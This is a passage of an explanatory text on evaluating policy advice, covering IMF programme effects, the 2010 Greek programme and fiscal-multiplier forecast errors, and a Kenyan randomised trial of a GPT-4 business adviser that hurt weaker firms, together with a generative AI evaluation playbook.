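In 2021 the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which works separately from the staff who run programmes, published its own estimate of how programmes affected growth from 2008 to 2019. *Cross-Country Analysis of Program Design and Growth Outcomes* (Kim, Atsebi and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, which models both which countries enter programmes and how growth depends on a country's circumstances, so the estimate can still be sound if one of the two models is wrong. An "off-track" programme is one that broke down after the country had passed at least two reviews.

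| Effect on yearly growth (points) | Completed programmes only | With off-track programmes added |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | +0.72 | +0.57 |
| Countries on ordinary loan terms | +0.66 | +0.31 |
| Poor countries eligible for cheap loans | +1.05 | +0.70 |

In its main report, the evaluation office leads with the figure for completed programmes, about 0.7 points, and interprets the drop in the second column as a sign that finishing a programme matters. This may be true, but the figures would look the same if finishing made no difference.

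Suppose that ten countries enter programmes that have no effect. Export prices then happen to rise for five countries, adding 2 points to growth, and fall for the other five, subtracting 2 points. The second five collect less tax, miss their deficit targets and drop out. An evaluator who looks only at completed programmes will find a gain of 2 points. Growth affected which programmes were completed, so looking only at those reintroduces selection bias.

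Even the second column is incomplete. Of the 131 programmes in the evaluation, 82 were completed, 27 went off track and 22 collapsed so quickly that Kim and colleagues had no outcome data for them. If those 22 countries did badly, the average effect of starting a programme is below 0.57 points. That average matters most to a government deciding whether to apply, because it can't know in advance whether it will complete the programme.

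The same problem affects the finding that conditions help. Among countries on ordinary loan terms, growth was 0.87 points higher where governments carried out more of the promised reforms and 0.37 points lower where they carried out fewer. A government with a growing economy and a secure majority will find it easier to pass reforms. The method adjusts for recorded differences between countries that enter programmes and those that don't, but Bas and Stone objected that a government's commitment to reform isn't recorded.

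### When the IMF's staff study the IMF

Balima and Sokolova collected 994 estimates of the effect of IMF programmes on growth from 36 studies published or circulated by late 2018. The average was a gain of 0.36 points a year, but the standard deviation was 1.47, about four times as large. Half of the estimates were 0.04 or lower. Most of the table covers the 901 estimates for the growth rate itself and excludes those for other measures, such as the change in growth from one period to the next.

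| Group of estimates | Number | Average effect on growth (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 994 | +0.36 |
| All estimates for the growth rate itself | 901 | +0.28 |
| Effect within two years | 523 | +0.34 |
| Effect after two to nine years | 318 | −0.07 |
| Effect after ten years or more | 60 | +1.65 |
| At least one author on the IMF's staff | 141 | +1.03 |
| No author on the IMF's staff | 760 | +0.14 |

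The pattern over time could mean that spending cuts hurt for several years before reforms start to help. But the long-run figure is based on only 60 estimates, and the difference was no longer statistically clear when Balima and Sokolova accounted for the tendency of estimates from the same study to agree. Method made a more consistent difference, with studies that matched programme countries to similar countries without programmes giving results 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than simple regressions. Either matching deals better with selection, or it drops the worst-hit countries because there are no similar countries to match them with.

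Estimates by the IMF's staff are about 0.9 points higher than everyone else's. One explanation is selective reporting. An economist who tries many versions of an analysis may prefer those that make the employer look good, or may expect trouble getting the others released. Staff could also get higher numbers honestly, by studying programmes that work better, looking further ahead or using methods such as matching. They may also understand the programmes better than outsiders and so make fewer mistakes.

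The gap shrank to about 0.5 points when Balima and Sokolova adjusted for differences in data and method. It was statistically clear in some versions of the analysis but could easily have been chance in others, and it disappeared when they gave more weight to precise estimates. Giving each study equal weight, however many estimates it reported, cuts the staff average from 1.03 to 0.29, compared with 0.04 for all the growth-rate estimates. So a few staff papers that reported many high estimates account for much of the raw gap.

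None of this rules out bias. If researchers do select favourable results, this is easiest in imprecise studies, because their results vary more from one version to the next. But the evidence for a general bias among staff is weaker than the raw gap suggests, and outsiders such as Bas and Stone, and Kuruc, also found positive effects.

Newiak and Willems were both at the IMF when they wrote the PSI study, which is a reason to check their work. They published the weights and the figures behind them, so readers can do that and see how much the result depends on the DRC. The evaluation office's report shows a more ordinary risk of self-evaluation, because it gives both numbers but leads with the better one, which is for completed programmes.

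### Deaths among newborns

Critics have long argued that spending cuts under IMF programmes damage health services. Pan, Ash and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The International Monetary Fund and Neonatal Mortality Rates, 1985-2018*, using data on deaths in the first month of life in 106 countries. They compared countries entering their first programme since 1985 with countries that had not yet entered one, from three years before entry to five years after.

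Neonatal mortality was 5.8 per cent higher after countries entered a programme than the comparison predicted. In Algeria, which entered one in 1989, it fell from 24.3 deaths per 1,000 births in 1988 to 21.6 in 1994. The estimates imply that it would have fallen to 20.5 without the programme, with about 4,300 fewer deaths over the period.

A conventional analysis of the same question gave a much smaller effect that could have been zero. Pan and colleagues have good reason to distrust it, because its comparison group includes countries that have already been through a programme. If programmes have lasting effects, those countries don't show what would happen without one.

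Their own comparison has a problem too, because mortality in the countries that entered programmes seemed to be on a different path beforehand. The difference was no longer significant once they allowed each world region its own trend, but the result still depends on that adjustment. They also found that mortality rose by 0.032 per cent with each additional condition. This fits the idea that conditions raise mortality, but the IMF may also set more conditions for countries in deeper trouble.

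Pan and colleagues found that GDP per head was 6.9 per cent lower after countries entered a programme, which is hard to reconcile with the gains that Kuruc and the evaluation office report. The most likely reason is that Pan and colleagues adjusted for banking crises but otherwise compared countries in trouble with more stable ones. Some of the extra newborn deaths may therefore be due to the crisis that led the country to the IMF. A fairer test would apply Kuruc's design to newborn deaths by comparing crises with and without an IMF programme.

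## IMF budget advice: judging advice by its reasoning and forecasts

Even if economists agreed on how IMF programmes affect growth on average, a finance minister would still need to know whether a particular piece of advice was sound. Evaluators have tried to judge this by examining the IMF's reasoning and comparing its forecasts with what happened. Greece is the best-documented case because several teams have investigated why the IMF's forecast for its economy was badly wrong.

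### The Greek programme of 2010

In October 2009 a newly elected Greek government announced that the budget deficit was far larger than its predecessor had admitted. The deficit for the year was eventually put at over 15 per cent of GDP, and public debt had reached 129 per cent. Investors became unwilling to lend, and in May 2010 the other euro countries and the IMF agreed to lend Greece €110 billion. The IMF's share was €30 billion, at the time its largest loan ever relative to a country's financial stake in the fund.

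The programme required Greece to bring the deficit below 3 per cent of GDP by 2014. It included spending cuts and tax rises worth 11 per cent of GDP by 2013, on top of measures worth 5 per cent that the government had taken earlier in 2010. Countries in trouble often let their currency fall, which makes their exports cheaper. Greece used the euro and could not do this, so it would have to hold down wages and open up protected industries instead. It would also keep paying its private creditors in full.

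| | Forecast in May 2010 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in GDP, 2009–12 | −5.5% | −17% |
| Unemployment in 2012 | 15% | 25% |
| Improvement in the budget before interest payments, 2009–11 | 7.7% of GDP | 8.1% of GDP |
| Return to borrowing from private investors | 2012 | Missed |

Greece followed the budget advice. It improved its budget slightly more than planned, though partly by leaving bills unpaid. The recession was still three times as deep as forecast. The government made much less progress on opening up protected industries, selling state property and loosening labour laws. In March 2012 it restructured its debt after all, which reduced privately held debt by 60 per cent.

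In *Greece* (2013), a review of the programme, IMF staff admitted "notable failures" and called the growth forecasts too optimistic. They still thought the policies were broadly right and a deep recession unavoidable. They conceded that restructuring the debt at the start would have been better for Greece, but the other euro countries had refused to do so.

*The IMF and the Crises in Greece, Ireland, and Portugal* (2016), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, was harsher. It found that the lenders had kept to an increasingly unworkable strategy for too long. It also criticised how the IMF had changed its rules. For a loan this large, staff normally had to find a high probability that the country could sustain its debt. They could not do so for Greece, so the IMF created an exception for crises that might spread to other countries. The change went to the IMF's Executive Board as part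 of the loan request, without the careful review such decisions usually get.

### Why the collapse doesn't settle the question

Greek output fell by 17 per cent after the IMF's advice, but that alone does not show the advice was bad, because Greece had no painless option. If the country had defaulted and received no loans, it would have had to close a deficit of around 10 per cent of GDP, before interest, within months. The IMF review argues that output would then probably have fallen even further.

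That defence compares the programme with the worst alternative. The lenders could have provided more money and allowed slower cuts, or restructured the debt in 2010. Even if a deep recession was unavoidable, it may not have had to reach 17 per cent. The unfinished reforms don't excuse the advice either, because a good adviser also has to judge whether a government can carry out a plan.

A synthetic control would help little here because it needs similar countries without an IMF programme. Greece was the first euro country to need a rescue, and Ireland and Portugal, two of the closest comparisons, had IMF programmes by May 2011. In *The IMF's Role in Greece*, Wyplosz and Sgherri (2016) decided they could not judge the IMF by the outcome, its forecast errors for Greece or a comparison with another strategy, so they relied on interviews and internal documents.

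### Forecast errors as a test

In 2012 and 2013, Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, and his colleague Daniel Leigh looked for a pattern in forecast errors across many countries. Such a pattern is more revealing than a single wrong forecast, which may be bad luck. Blanchard and Leigh suspected that forecasters had underestimated the fiscal multiplier, the output lost for each unit of budget cuts. With a multiplier of 0.5, a cut of €1 billion lowers output by €500 million.

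For each country i, they compared the error in the growth forecast with the budget cuts that forecasters already knew about:

growth forecast errorᵢ = α + β × planned budget cutᵢ + εᵢ

The forecast error is actual growth over two years minus forecast growth. The planned cut is the forecast improvement in the budget balance, adjusted for the state of the economy, as a percentage of potential GDP. The constant α is any forecast error common to all the countries, and εᵢ covers everything else that affected country i.

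If forecasters had used the right multiplier, they would already have allowed for the damage from the cuts. Their errors would then have nothing to do with the size of the cuts, and β would be zero. In this invented example, forecasters assumed a multiplier of 0.5 and the true one was 1.6:

| Country | Planned cut (% of GDP) | Forecast growth | Actual growth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4.0% | 3.9% | −0.1 |
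| B | 3 | 3.0% | 0.7% | −2.3 |
| C | 5 | 2.0% | −2.5% | −4.5 |

Each extra point of cuts makes the error 1.1 points worse, so β is −1.1. That is the gap between the assumed multiplier and the true one. If a boom abroad had added a point to growth in all three countries, α would have risen and β would have stayed the same.

Blanchard and Leigh's actual estimate for 26 European countries in 2010–11 was also about −1.1, with a margin of error of 0.5. If nothing else explains the pattern, forecasters had underestimated the multiplier by about 1.1. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, IMF staff used a multiplier of 0.5 because it was the average they had assumed for advanced economies in the past. Adding 1.1 gives a true multiplier of about 1.6.

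There were good reasons to expect a larger multiplier than usual. Households that can't borrow have to spend less when their income falls. A central bank can normally offset part of the effect of budget cuts by lowering interest rates, but rates were already close to zero, and Greece had no central bank that could set rates for Greece alone. Greece also traded relatively little for a small country, so the cuts fell mostly on its own producers.

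With a larger multiplier, spending cuts can raise the debt ratio they were meant to lower. Suppose that Greece's debt would stay at 129 per cent of GDP without any cuts, and that the government collects 40 cents of each euro of output. It then cuts spending by 1 per cent of GDP. With a multiplier of 0.5, output falls by 0.5 per cent and the government loses 0.2 per cent of GDP in revenue, so debt falls to 128.8 per cent of the smaller GDP. With a multiplier of 1, debt rises to 129.7 per cent. The ratio may still improve later if output recovers, but in the first years the country has lower output and a higher debt ratio.

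IMF staff later doubled the multiplier in the Greek programme to about 1. The cuts planned for 2010 and 2011 were worth about 10 per cent of GDP after adjusting for the state of the economy, so the higher multiplier adds roughly 5 points to the expected fall in output. This would account for somewhat less than half of the 11.5-point error in the forecast for 2012. In Portugal, research for the Independent Evaluation Office found that a multiplier of 1.1 would have eliminated the cumulative error.

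### Challenges and later estimates

The countries that planned the largest cuts were usually in the most trouble, so something other than the cuts may explain why their growth fell short of forecasts. This is the same selection bias that arises in comparisons of earnings. The OECD, a research and policy body for mostly rich countries, pointed to interest rates. Forecasters had assumed that the euro crisis would fade and that the troubled governments' borrowing costs would fall. If that assumption was wrong, growth would have fallen furthest short in those countries, whatever the size of the multiplier.

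The OECD also suggested that the result depended on Greece. With only 26 countries, one with very large cuts and a very large forecast error can noticeably change the slope of the fitted line. CPB, a Dutch government research institute, later repeated the analysis with revised data and added two more periods. It kept Greece in the sample, so its results do not show whether the original finding depended on Greece.

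| Two-year period | β, Blanchard and Leigh | β, CPB |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–10 | −0.70 (±0.36) | −0.67 (±0.41) |
| 2010–11 | −1.10 (±0.50) | −1.31 (±0.86) |
| 2011–12 | −0.47 (±0.88) | −0.48 (±1.05) |
| 2012–13 | −0.36 (±0.29) | −0.50 (±0.56) |
| 2013–14 | | +0.09 (±0.55) |
| 2014–15 | | +0.04 (±1.83) |

The pattern holds in the revised data for the first two periods. The evidence for 2012–13 is weaker, partly because Blanchard and Leigh had to use the IMF's latest predictions for those years instead of actual results. CPB found no clear relationship for 2011 to 2015 as a whole.

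A coefficient near zero means that the size of budget cuts no longer predicted the forecast errors. The cuts could still have been harmful, because the coefficient would also be near zero if forecasters had learned to use larger multipliers. CPB mentions this possibility, along with the simpler one that the crisis was ending. The regression can't distinguish between them without a record of the multipliers that forecasters used.

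The pattern was also mostly European. Wyplosz and Sgherri estimated a slope of −0.89 for European Union countries in 2010–11, but only −0.11 for countries elsewhere that can borrow from private investors. Across 21 large IMF programmes since 1995, including five in the euro area, the slope was close to zero. This fits the idea that cuts do more damage when a country can't lower its own interest rates or let its currency fall, but it fits the OECD's explanation equally well, since the surprise over borrowing costs was also European.

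The test is therefore much stronger evidence that the forecasts were flawed than it is of the exact multiplier. The first finding is already useful for judging advice, because a government deciding how fast to cut needs to know how much the cuts will reduce output, and the IMF's forecasts understated this most where the planned cuts were largest.

### The 2025 review of budget advice

The IMF reviews its members' economies about once a year and usually recommends a tighter or looser budget, even to countries that aren't borrowing from it. In December 2025, its Independent Evaluation Office published *IMF Advice on Fiscal Policy*, which covers this advice from 2008 to 2023.

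The evaluators judged the advice against the IMF's own framework for advising members, whose aims are to steady the economy, keep public debt sustainable and support long-run growth and public services. They asked whether the advice suited each country's needs, matched the IMF's global message and was consistent across similar countries. They did not try to estimate the advice's effect on growth or debt.

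They studied 35 countries and two currency unions in depth, surveyed officials and the heads of IMF missions, and interviewed staff, governments and outside experts. They also used a large language model to classify the budget stance recommended in every annual country report from 1998 to 2023, which let them look for patterns in far more reports than a small team could read. But they found that the reports did not always give clear advice on the stance, and a model's classification of a vague recommendation is a guess.

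The IMF mostly advised countries to tighten their budgets, especially outside the advanced economies. During global crises it publicly urged governments to spend, but its advice to individual countries tended to be more cautious. It also adjusted its advice more in response to a weak economy in rich countries than in poorer ones, and more in response to a trade and income deficit with the rest of the world than to a surplus.

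This pattern suggests a bias towards tightening but doesn't prove one. Poorer countries often have fewer lenders and higher borrowing costs, so the same slump may leave them less room to spend. A fair test would compare countries that differ in income but have similar debts and access to loans. Even if that test found equal treatment, the IMF could be giving every country the same bad advice.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office also found that staff rarely estimated how their recommended budget would affect the economy of a poor or middle-income country, though they often did so for rich ones. Scarce data are a fair excuse in some countries. But if a report recommends cuts worth 2 per cent of GDP without estimating the effect on output, nobody can later check whether staff understood that effect. The evaluators also examined how countries responded to the advice, which is hard to measure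 when the advice is vague, because officials can't clearly follow or reject a recommendation that doesn't specify a direction.

IMF staff consistently advised governments to reduce deficits over the medium term, yet debt problems kept growing. Governments may have ignored the advice, or they may have followed it and then had to borrow during the pandemic. The cuts may also have slowed growth so much that they did little to reduce debt. Comparing the advice with the framework can't distinguish between these explanations.

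The Bretton Woods Project, a British group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, saw the evaluation as confirming long-standing complaints. *IEO's fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* emphasizes the finding that advice to poorer countries often put deficit reduction ahead of other options. It also objects that the IMF had tools for estimating how cuts affect rich and poor households but did not use them systematically, and it quotes campaigners who accuse the IMF of continuing to push austerity.

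The complaint about unused tools is well founded because, according to the IMF's own research, cuts that hit the poor can provoke a backlash against reform. The evaluation does not fully support the broader charge of austerity, since it also found that staff relied less on spending cuts over time and paid more attention to social spending. The disagreement is partly about goals, as the Bretton Woods Project criticises the IMF for aiming benefits at the poorest when other international agencies increasingly favour benefits for everyone. An evaluation that uses the IMF's framework as its standard is poorly suited to judging whether that framework has the right aims.

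### Tracing causes in a single country

Evaluators who have only one case can test parts of a causal explanation. The Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed contribution analysis around 2000 for programmes without a usable control group. To apply it to advice, an evaluator writes down each step by which the advice should have led to the result, looks for evidence for each one, and does the same for rival explanations. The aim is to decide whether the advice plausibly contributed, without estimating by how much.

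Take the claim that the programme's budget cuts helped make the Greek recession deeper than forecast.

| Step | Evidence | What the evidence rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Greece made the cuts | The budget before interest improved by 8.1% of GDP in two years | That Greece ignored the budget advice |
| The programme demanded more cuts as output fell | The lenders tightened deficit limits in euros, Greece adopted new measures in 2011, and the targets eased only in December 2011 | That the programme allowed the deficit to widen with the recession |
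| Lower spending at home reduced output | Domestic demand and imports fell sharply, while exports were only a small part of the economy | That weak demand abroad caused most of the fall |

In January 2010, before the IMF programme, Greece had promised the European Commission that it would cut its deficit to 3 per cent of GDP by 2012. The programme gave it until 2014. So the IMF did not introduce the idea of rapid cuts, and without the loans Greece might have had to cut faster. The cuts may still have deepened the recession, even if the programme made them smaller than they would have been without it.

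Contribution analysis can reject a proposed cause when a step linking it to the outcome never happened. Some critics blamed Greece's depression partly on the IMF's reforms of labour laws and protected industries. Blanchard replied in 2015 that Greece had not carried out most of them. Reforms that were not carried out might have frightened investors, but they could not have done damage by changing how firms hired or competed.

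Process tracing, which political scientists use to study single events, concentrates on evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under another. The logic fits in one line:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the explanation is true / chance of the evidence if the rival is true)

In Greece, the main rival explanation to the budget cuts is fear that the country would leave the euro. Investment fell by nearly 20 per cent in 2011. Suppose a fall this large was 80 per cent likely if the cuts were mainly to blame, and 90 per cent likely if fear was. An evaluator who began with even odds would then move only to 0.89 to 1 on the cuts. The fall was large, but it is weak evidence for either explanation because it was likely under both.

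Timing is a little more informative. Wyplosz and Sgherri say the programme was roughly on track until March 2011, then deteriorated sharply over the following year as fear of a euro exit grew. If the wrong multiplier alone explained the shortfall, output should have fallen clearly short of the forecast in 2010, when Greece was already making large cuts. This suggests that fear played a substantial part. However, Greek statisticians later found that GDP had fallen 1.4 per cent more in 2010 than they first reported, and Greece adopted further cuts in 2011, so the two causes overlap.

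A stronger test would compare places or industries that the two causes should have affected differently. If the cuts caused most of the damage, towns with many public employees and pensioners should have lost shops and jobs sooner than other towns with similar banks and industries. If fear caused most of it, businesses that depended on loans or long-term investment should have suffered first.

Process tracing can rule out an explanation when evidence that the explanation requires is missing. Neither it nor contribution analysis can show how much output Greece would have lost under a different programme. The evidence supports the view that budget cuts and fear of a euro exit both deepened the recession, but it doesn't show how much of the 17 per cent was due to each.

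### Judging the process or the outcome

Evaluators can review a process before the results are in. In May 2010 a careful reviewer of the Greek programme could have asked why IMF staff were using an average multiplier for a country they knew to be unusual. Research had already indicated that multipliers were larger in deep recessions when central banks couldn't cut rates. In April the economists Daniel Gros and Cinzia Alcidi had predicted a 15 per cent fall in Greek GDP and put the multiplier at up to 2.5.

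The growth forecast was also hard to reconcile with the IMF's own estimates. The IMF estimated that Greece needed to become 20 to 30 per cent more competitive, but projected that only about 3 points of that gap would close by 2013. The programme still assumed that reforms and restored confidence would produce a quick recovery from 2012. A reviewer could have asked whether that was realistic before the economy collapsed.

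A process can look careful and still rest on a wrong model. IMF staff warned that the programme was risky and tested how debt would respond to lower growth, higher interest rates and falling prices. Their growth forecasts for 2010 and 2011 were slightly lower than the average private forecast. A reviewer who checked for warnings, alternative scenarios and agreement with other experts could have approved the work. But the scenarios were mild compared with what happened, and the private forecasts were even less accurate.

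Better procedure might not have helped either. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office acknowledges that involving the Executive Board earlier might not have changed the decision to lend without restructuring the debt. If the Board had spent another month discussing a forecast built on the same multiplier, the decision would have been more legitimate but no better informed about how much the cuts would shrink the economy. The office set out to assess how the IMF made its decisions, not whether they were right. Even assessing the process was difficult, because staff had prepared some documents outside the usual channels and the evaluators could not be sure they had seen everything.

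A comparison with Ireland shows a different weakness in judging advice only by outcomes. IMF staff used a multiplier of about 0.5 there too, and the evaluation office found it broadly appropriate because Ireland trades so much that foreign producers bear much of the loss when the Irish spend less. An evaluator looking only at results would praise the assumption in Ireland, though the same assumption did badly in Greece. An evaluator reviewing the process would ask in both countries whether staff had a reason to think 0.5 suited that economy.

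Hindsight can also distort process reviews. By 2016 reviewers knew how far Greek output had fallen, which made the April 2010 warning look more persuasive than it may have seemed at the time. One remedy is to give reviewers only the documents and forecasts available on the day of the decision and ask for their verdict before they learn the result. This works best for obscure cases, because few economists could now read the Greek programme without remembering how it ended.

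Reviewing the reasoning is the better way to judge a single decision, because its result depends heavily on luck and on what other people do. But comparing many forecasts with results may be the only way to find an error that nearly all experts share. Blanchard and Leigh's coefficient for 2009–10 was already about −0.7. If the IMF had made that comparison as soon as the 2010 figures came in, it might have had a warning in 2011, while it was still largely keeping to its original growth forecasts for Greece.

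Earlier evaluations of IMF crisis lending had recommended agreeing at the outset on signs that a strategy was failing, as a further safeguard. For Greece, the lenders could have promised to recalculate the programme with a larger multiplier if output fell 2 points further than forecast. They would also have needed to agree in advance on who would pay for slower cuts. Without that agreement, any change to the forecast required the lenders to negotiate again, and the original growth projections stayed largely in place for more than 18 months.

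## An AI business adviser in Kenya, and how to evaluate a tool that keeps changing

The IMF advises one government at a time, so nobody could see how Greece would have fared on different advice. An AI adviser can serve thousands of people for a few dollars each, so researchers can easily choose at random who gets it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a paper by Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke and colleagues in the journal *Management Science*, describes a 2023 trial that gave an AI adviser to randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya. On average the adviser made no detectable difference, but it seems to have harmed the weaker businesses. It ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced many times, so evaluators also have to ask how useful a result is once the product they tested is gone.

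### Advice over WhatsApp

The researchers found 640 owners through Facebook advertisements that didn't mention AI. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The businesses included food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to receive the adviser and the other 318 to receive a set of business guides.

Owners reached the adviser through WhatsApp, the messaging service that most Kenyans use. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with little money and to answer each question with three to five suggestions. Owners could type a suggestion's number to get more detail on it.

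Otis and colleagues print one conversation with a milk seller from the weaker half of the sample. The seller asked the AI adviser what else to stock, picked "dairy products" from its list, and later reported that customers did not like the new cheese and yoghurt. When the seller asked for new ideas after that, the AI first suggested making cheese.

The control group got links to free training guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. The guides served as a placebo, so that both groups had received something from the researchers and had a similar reason to report good news about their sales. Hardly anyone seems to have read them, and only one of the 640 owners mentioned a guide when describing changes to the business. But an unread guide can't reproduce every side effect of using a chatbot. For example, typing out a problem may help an owner think it through,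 whatever the chatbot answers.

Before the trial, 36 per cent of the owners used ChatGPT at least once a week. (In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers write that 80 per cent had never used generative AI, which conflicts with their own survey.) The trial therefore measured what this adviser added to whatever help the owners could already find.

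### A loss for weaker businesses

Otis and colleagues asked owners for their revenue and profit over the past week and the past month, and combined the four answers into one index. They split the sample in half by how well each business had done before the trial. The table gives the published estimates. The p-value is the chance of an estimate at least this far from zero if the adviser made no difference, and the last column gives the p-value corrected for the number of tests.

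| Group | Estimated effect | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | None detected | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Weaker half | Revenue and profit nearly 10% lower | Below 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Stronger half | Revenue and profit over 15% higher | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Gap between the halves | Over 0.20 standard deviations | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The evidence for harm is firmer than the evidence for benefit. Otis and colleagues wrote in a preprint that stronger businesses "benefited by just over 15%", but in the published abstract they wrote only that these businesses "may have benefited". In the preprint, they also estimated the loss among weaker businesses at about 8 per cent and the gap between the two groups at 0.27 standard deviations.

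These are effects of being offered the adviser. About 90 per cent of the weaker owners with access used it, so the effect of using it would be only about a ninth larger.

The preprint's main estimate was an average gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.06 to 0.16. An early draft that Otis and colleagues circulated in February 2024 translates this into a rise of 3 to 4 per cent in revenue and profit, about a third of what in-person training achieves. The control group's profits averaged roughly $160 a month during the trial, so a 3 per cent gain would be worth about $5 a month, from a tool that cost a few dollars per user in total. The trial was too small to show whether such a gain exists. An official could reasonably want a bigger trial before dropping the idea, though a positive average would not help the owners who lost money.

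Otis and colleagues registered the split between weaker and stronger businesses in advance, so they did not find it by searching the data afterwards. They also registered splits by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT, neither of which showed any difference. They still had some freedom in measuring performance, because they had planned four versions of the index. Two of these used a scale similar to a logarithm and gave weaker results. The researchers prefer the other two because a logarithm-like scale reacts strongly to owners who report zero revenue, which is a good reason, but they settled on it after they had the data.

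### Two explanations from the same conversations

The researchers had also planned to explain their results with survey questions on seven subjects, including management practices, time management and innovation. The answers showed no consistent pattern. The researchers then examined the 4,810 messages that owners had sent and what owners wrote about changes in their businesses. This analysis was exploratory, and their explanation of the results changed between drafts.

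In the February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues attributed weaker owners' worse results to the harder problems they asked about. One of these owners wrote that low demand was bankrupting a shoe shop, while an owner with an easier question had 20,000 shillings to spend on expanding. They scored every question by how closely its language resembled a description of a business in deep trouble. Weaker owners' questions scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.10).

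Later versions drop this explanation and report that the two groups asked much the same things. A computer model used to predict an owner's group from the owner's questions was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, and it did no better with the adviser's answers. That result fits the new account, but the margin of error ran from 42 to 58 per cent, so the model could have missed a modest difference.

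According to the published explanation, owners received similar lists of advice but chose differently from them. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. For example, an internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash started selling cold drinks to waiting customers. Weaker owners picked generic advice, such as cutting prices or advertising more.

| Owners who mentioned discounts or advertising | Control group | Effect of the adviser (95% interval) |
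|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 41% | +12 points (2 to 22) |
| Stronger half | 55% | −5 points (−14 to 5) |

The weaker owners do seem to have moved towards discounts and advertising. But with the adviser, they only reached about the same rate of using these tactics as stronger owners without it, so the tactics can't be bad for everyone.

Mistakes other than discounts and advertising probably also contributed to the weaker half's average loss of nearly 10 per cent. If 12 in every 100 weaker owners took up discounts or advertising, and this caused the whole loss, each of those 12 must have lost around 80 per cent of their revenue and profit. The figures are imprecise, though, and if both are at the favourable end of their margins of error, the required loss falls to roughly 15 per cent, which is believable for a small shop. Some owners may also have cut prices without mentioning it.

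The evidence on stronger owners has a different weakness. Access to the adviser made them 10 percentage points more likely to mention AI when describing changes, compared with 2 points for weaker owners. Otis and colleagues think this suggests that stronger owners worked with the adviser to develop ideas, but people whose sales have risen may also be more willing to credit AI.

Even if owners did choose differently, money may also have mattered. An owner has to buy gaming accessories before renting them out, and a weaker owner might have picked the same idea but been unable to afford it. A follow-up trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some weaker owners a version of the adviser that never suggests discounts, and others the ordinary version plus a small grant. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that human coaches may help owners use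 AI advice well, which a randomised trial could also test.

### Two months of results

The trial ran for about five months, from May to November 2023, but the first three surveys came before anyone had the adviser. The four later surveys took place between early September and late October, so the results cover about two months of use.

That is long enough to detect a failed price cut but too short to judge a new product, because an owner pays for stock up front and may need months to find customers. Weaker owners' losses could also shrink if they learn which suggestions to ignore, or grow if a bad season closes the business. The trials of human consultants suggest that early results can understate or overstate lasting effects, since the job gains in Mexico appeared only after the first year and the tailors in Ghana gave up what they had learned.

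### After GPT-4

Nobody would build a business adviser on GPT-4 in late 2026. Whether the Kenyan result still matters depends on which part of it came from the model and which from the owners. The effect of an adviser on one owner is roughly a sum over every suggestion j:

effect = Σ (how much the adviser raises the chance that the owner does j) × (what j does to the business)

In this invented example, a price cut lowers an owner's profit by 20 per cent and a well-chosen new product raises it by 30 per cent.

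| | Weaker owner | Stronger owner |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of cutting prices | 30 points | 5 points |
| Extra chance of adding the right product | 10 points | 30 points |
| Effect on profit | −3% | +8% |
| Effect if a new model stops suggesting price cuts | +3% | +9% |

With the better model, the weaker owner gains instead of losing. The stronger owner still gains more, because the two still differ in how well they choose. If the published explanation is right, we should expect this sort of change. The size and direction of the effect in 2023 depended on GPT-4's suggestions, so they provide little evidence about a newer model. Some owners' tendency to pick poorly from a list of plausible ideas is more likely to last, because it comes from the owners rather than the model.

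This result may change, however. A newer AI adviser could ask to see the accounts, recommend one step instead of five and check a month later whether it worked, which would leave less to the owner's judgement. A more persuasive adviser could also lead owners to follow more of its bad advice. The counterfactual has also changed, because far more owners now have access to a capable chatbot, so a repeat of the trial would measure what a specialised adviser adds to the chatbots they already have.

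### The four-level playbook

Full trials take months or years, and AI companies change their models more often than that. One response is to break evaluation into stages and repeat the quick ones. The Center for Global Development published its *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* in April 2026 with the research group IDinsight and a funder called The Agency Fund. The playbook divides evaluation into four levels. Its contributors include Gabriel Demombynes, who tested the claims about the Millennium Villages, and Dean Karlan, who studied the tailors in Ghana.

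| Level | Question | Minimum evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Experts review its answers to at least 30 to 50 realistic questions against a pass mark, with at least one measure of safety |
| 2. Product | Do people use it and come back? | Automatic records of first and repeated use, and an A/B test of any improvement |
| 3. User | Does it change what people think, feel and do? | One measure of behaviour, a short self-report, an early sign of harm and a check against outside data |
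| 4. Impact | Does it improve incomes, health or learning? | A comparison with people who don't have it, large enough to cover subgroups, plus data on cost |

An A/B test is a small randomised trial in which some users get version A of a product and others get version B. It compares the two versions, while a level 4 evaluation compares having the product with not having it.

The levels help a team find where a product fails, but success at one level is only weak evidence of success at the next. Kenya's business adviser might well have passed the first three. Its suggestions were sensible on paper, 281 of the 322 owners with access used it, and owners repeated wording from its answers when describing what they had changed. Weaker businesses still lost money. Checking for early signs of harm at level 3 could have revealed this, but only if someone had planned to track price cuts among struggling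 shops.

For level 4, the playbook recommends testing one frozen version or a small number of labelled ones. A frozen version is easier to evaluate, but it may be obsolete by the time the results arrive. If the product changes during the trial, the result is closer to real use but averages over several versions. Comparing users from before and after an update would have the same weakness as the first results from the Millennium Villages, so a team that wants to know whether an update helped has to give the old and new versions to randomly assigned groups at the same time.

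The playbook also suggests a hold-out group, people who go without the product while everyone else gets each update. This lets evaluators measure the product's total effect at any date. The group becomes harder to maintain over time, partly because withholding something that works is hard to justify and partly because people in the group will find other chatbots.

### FarmerChat, level by level

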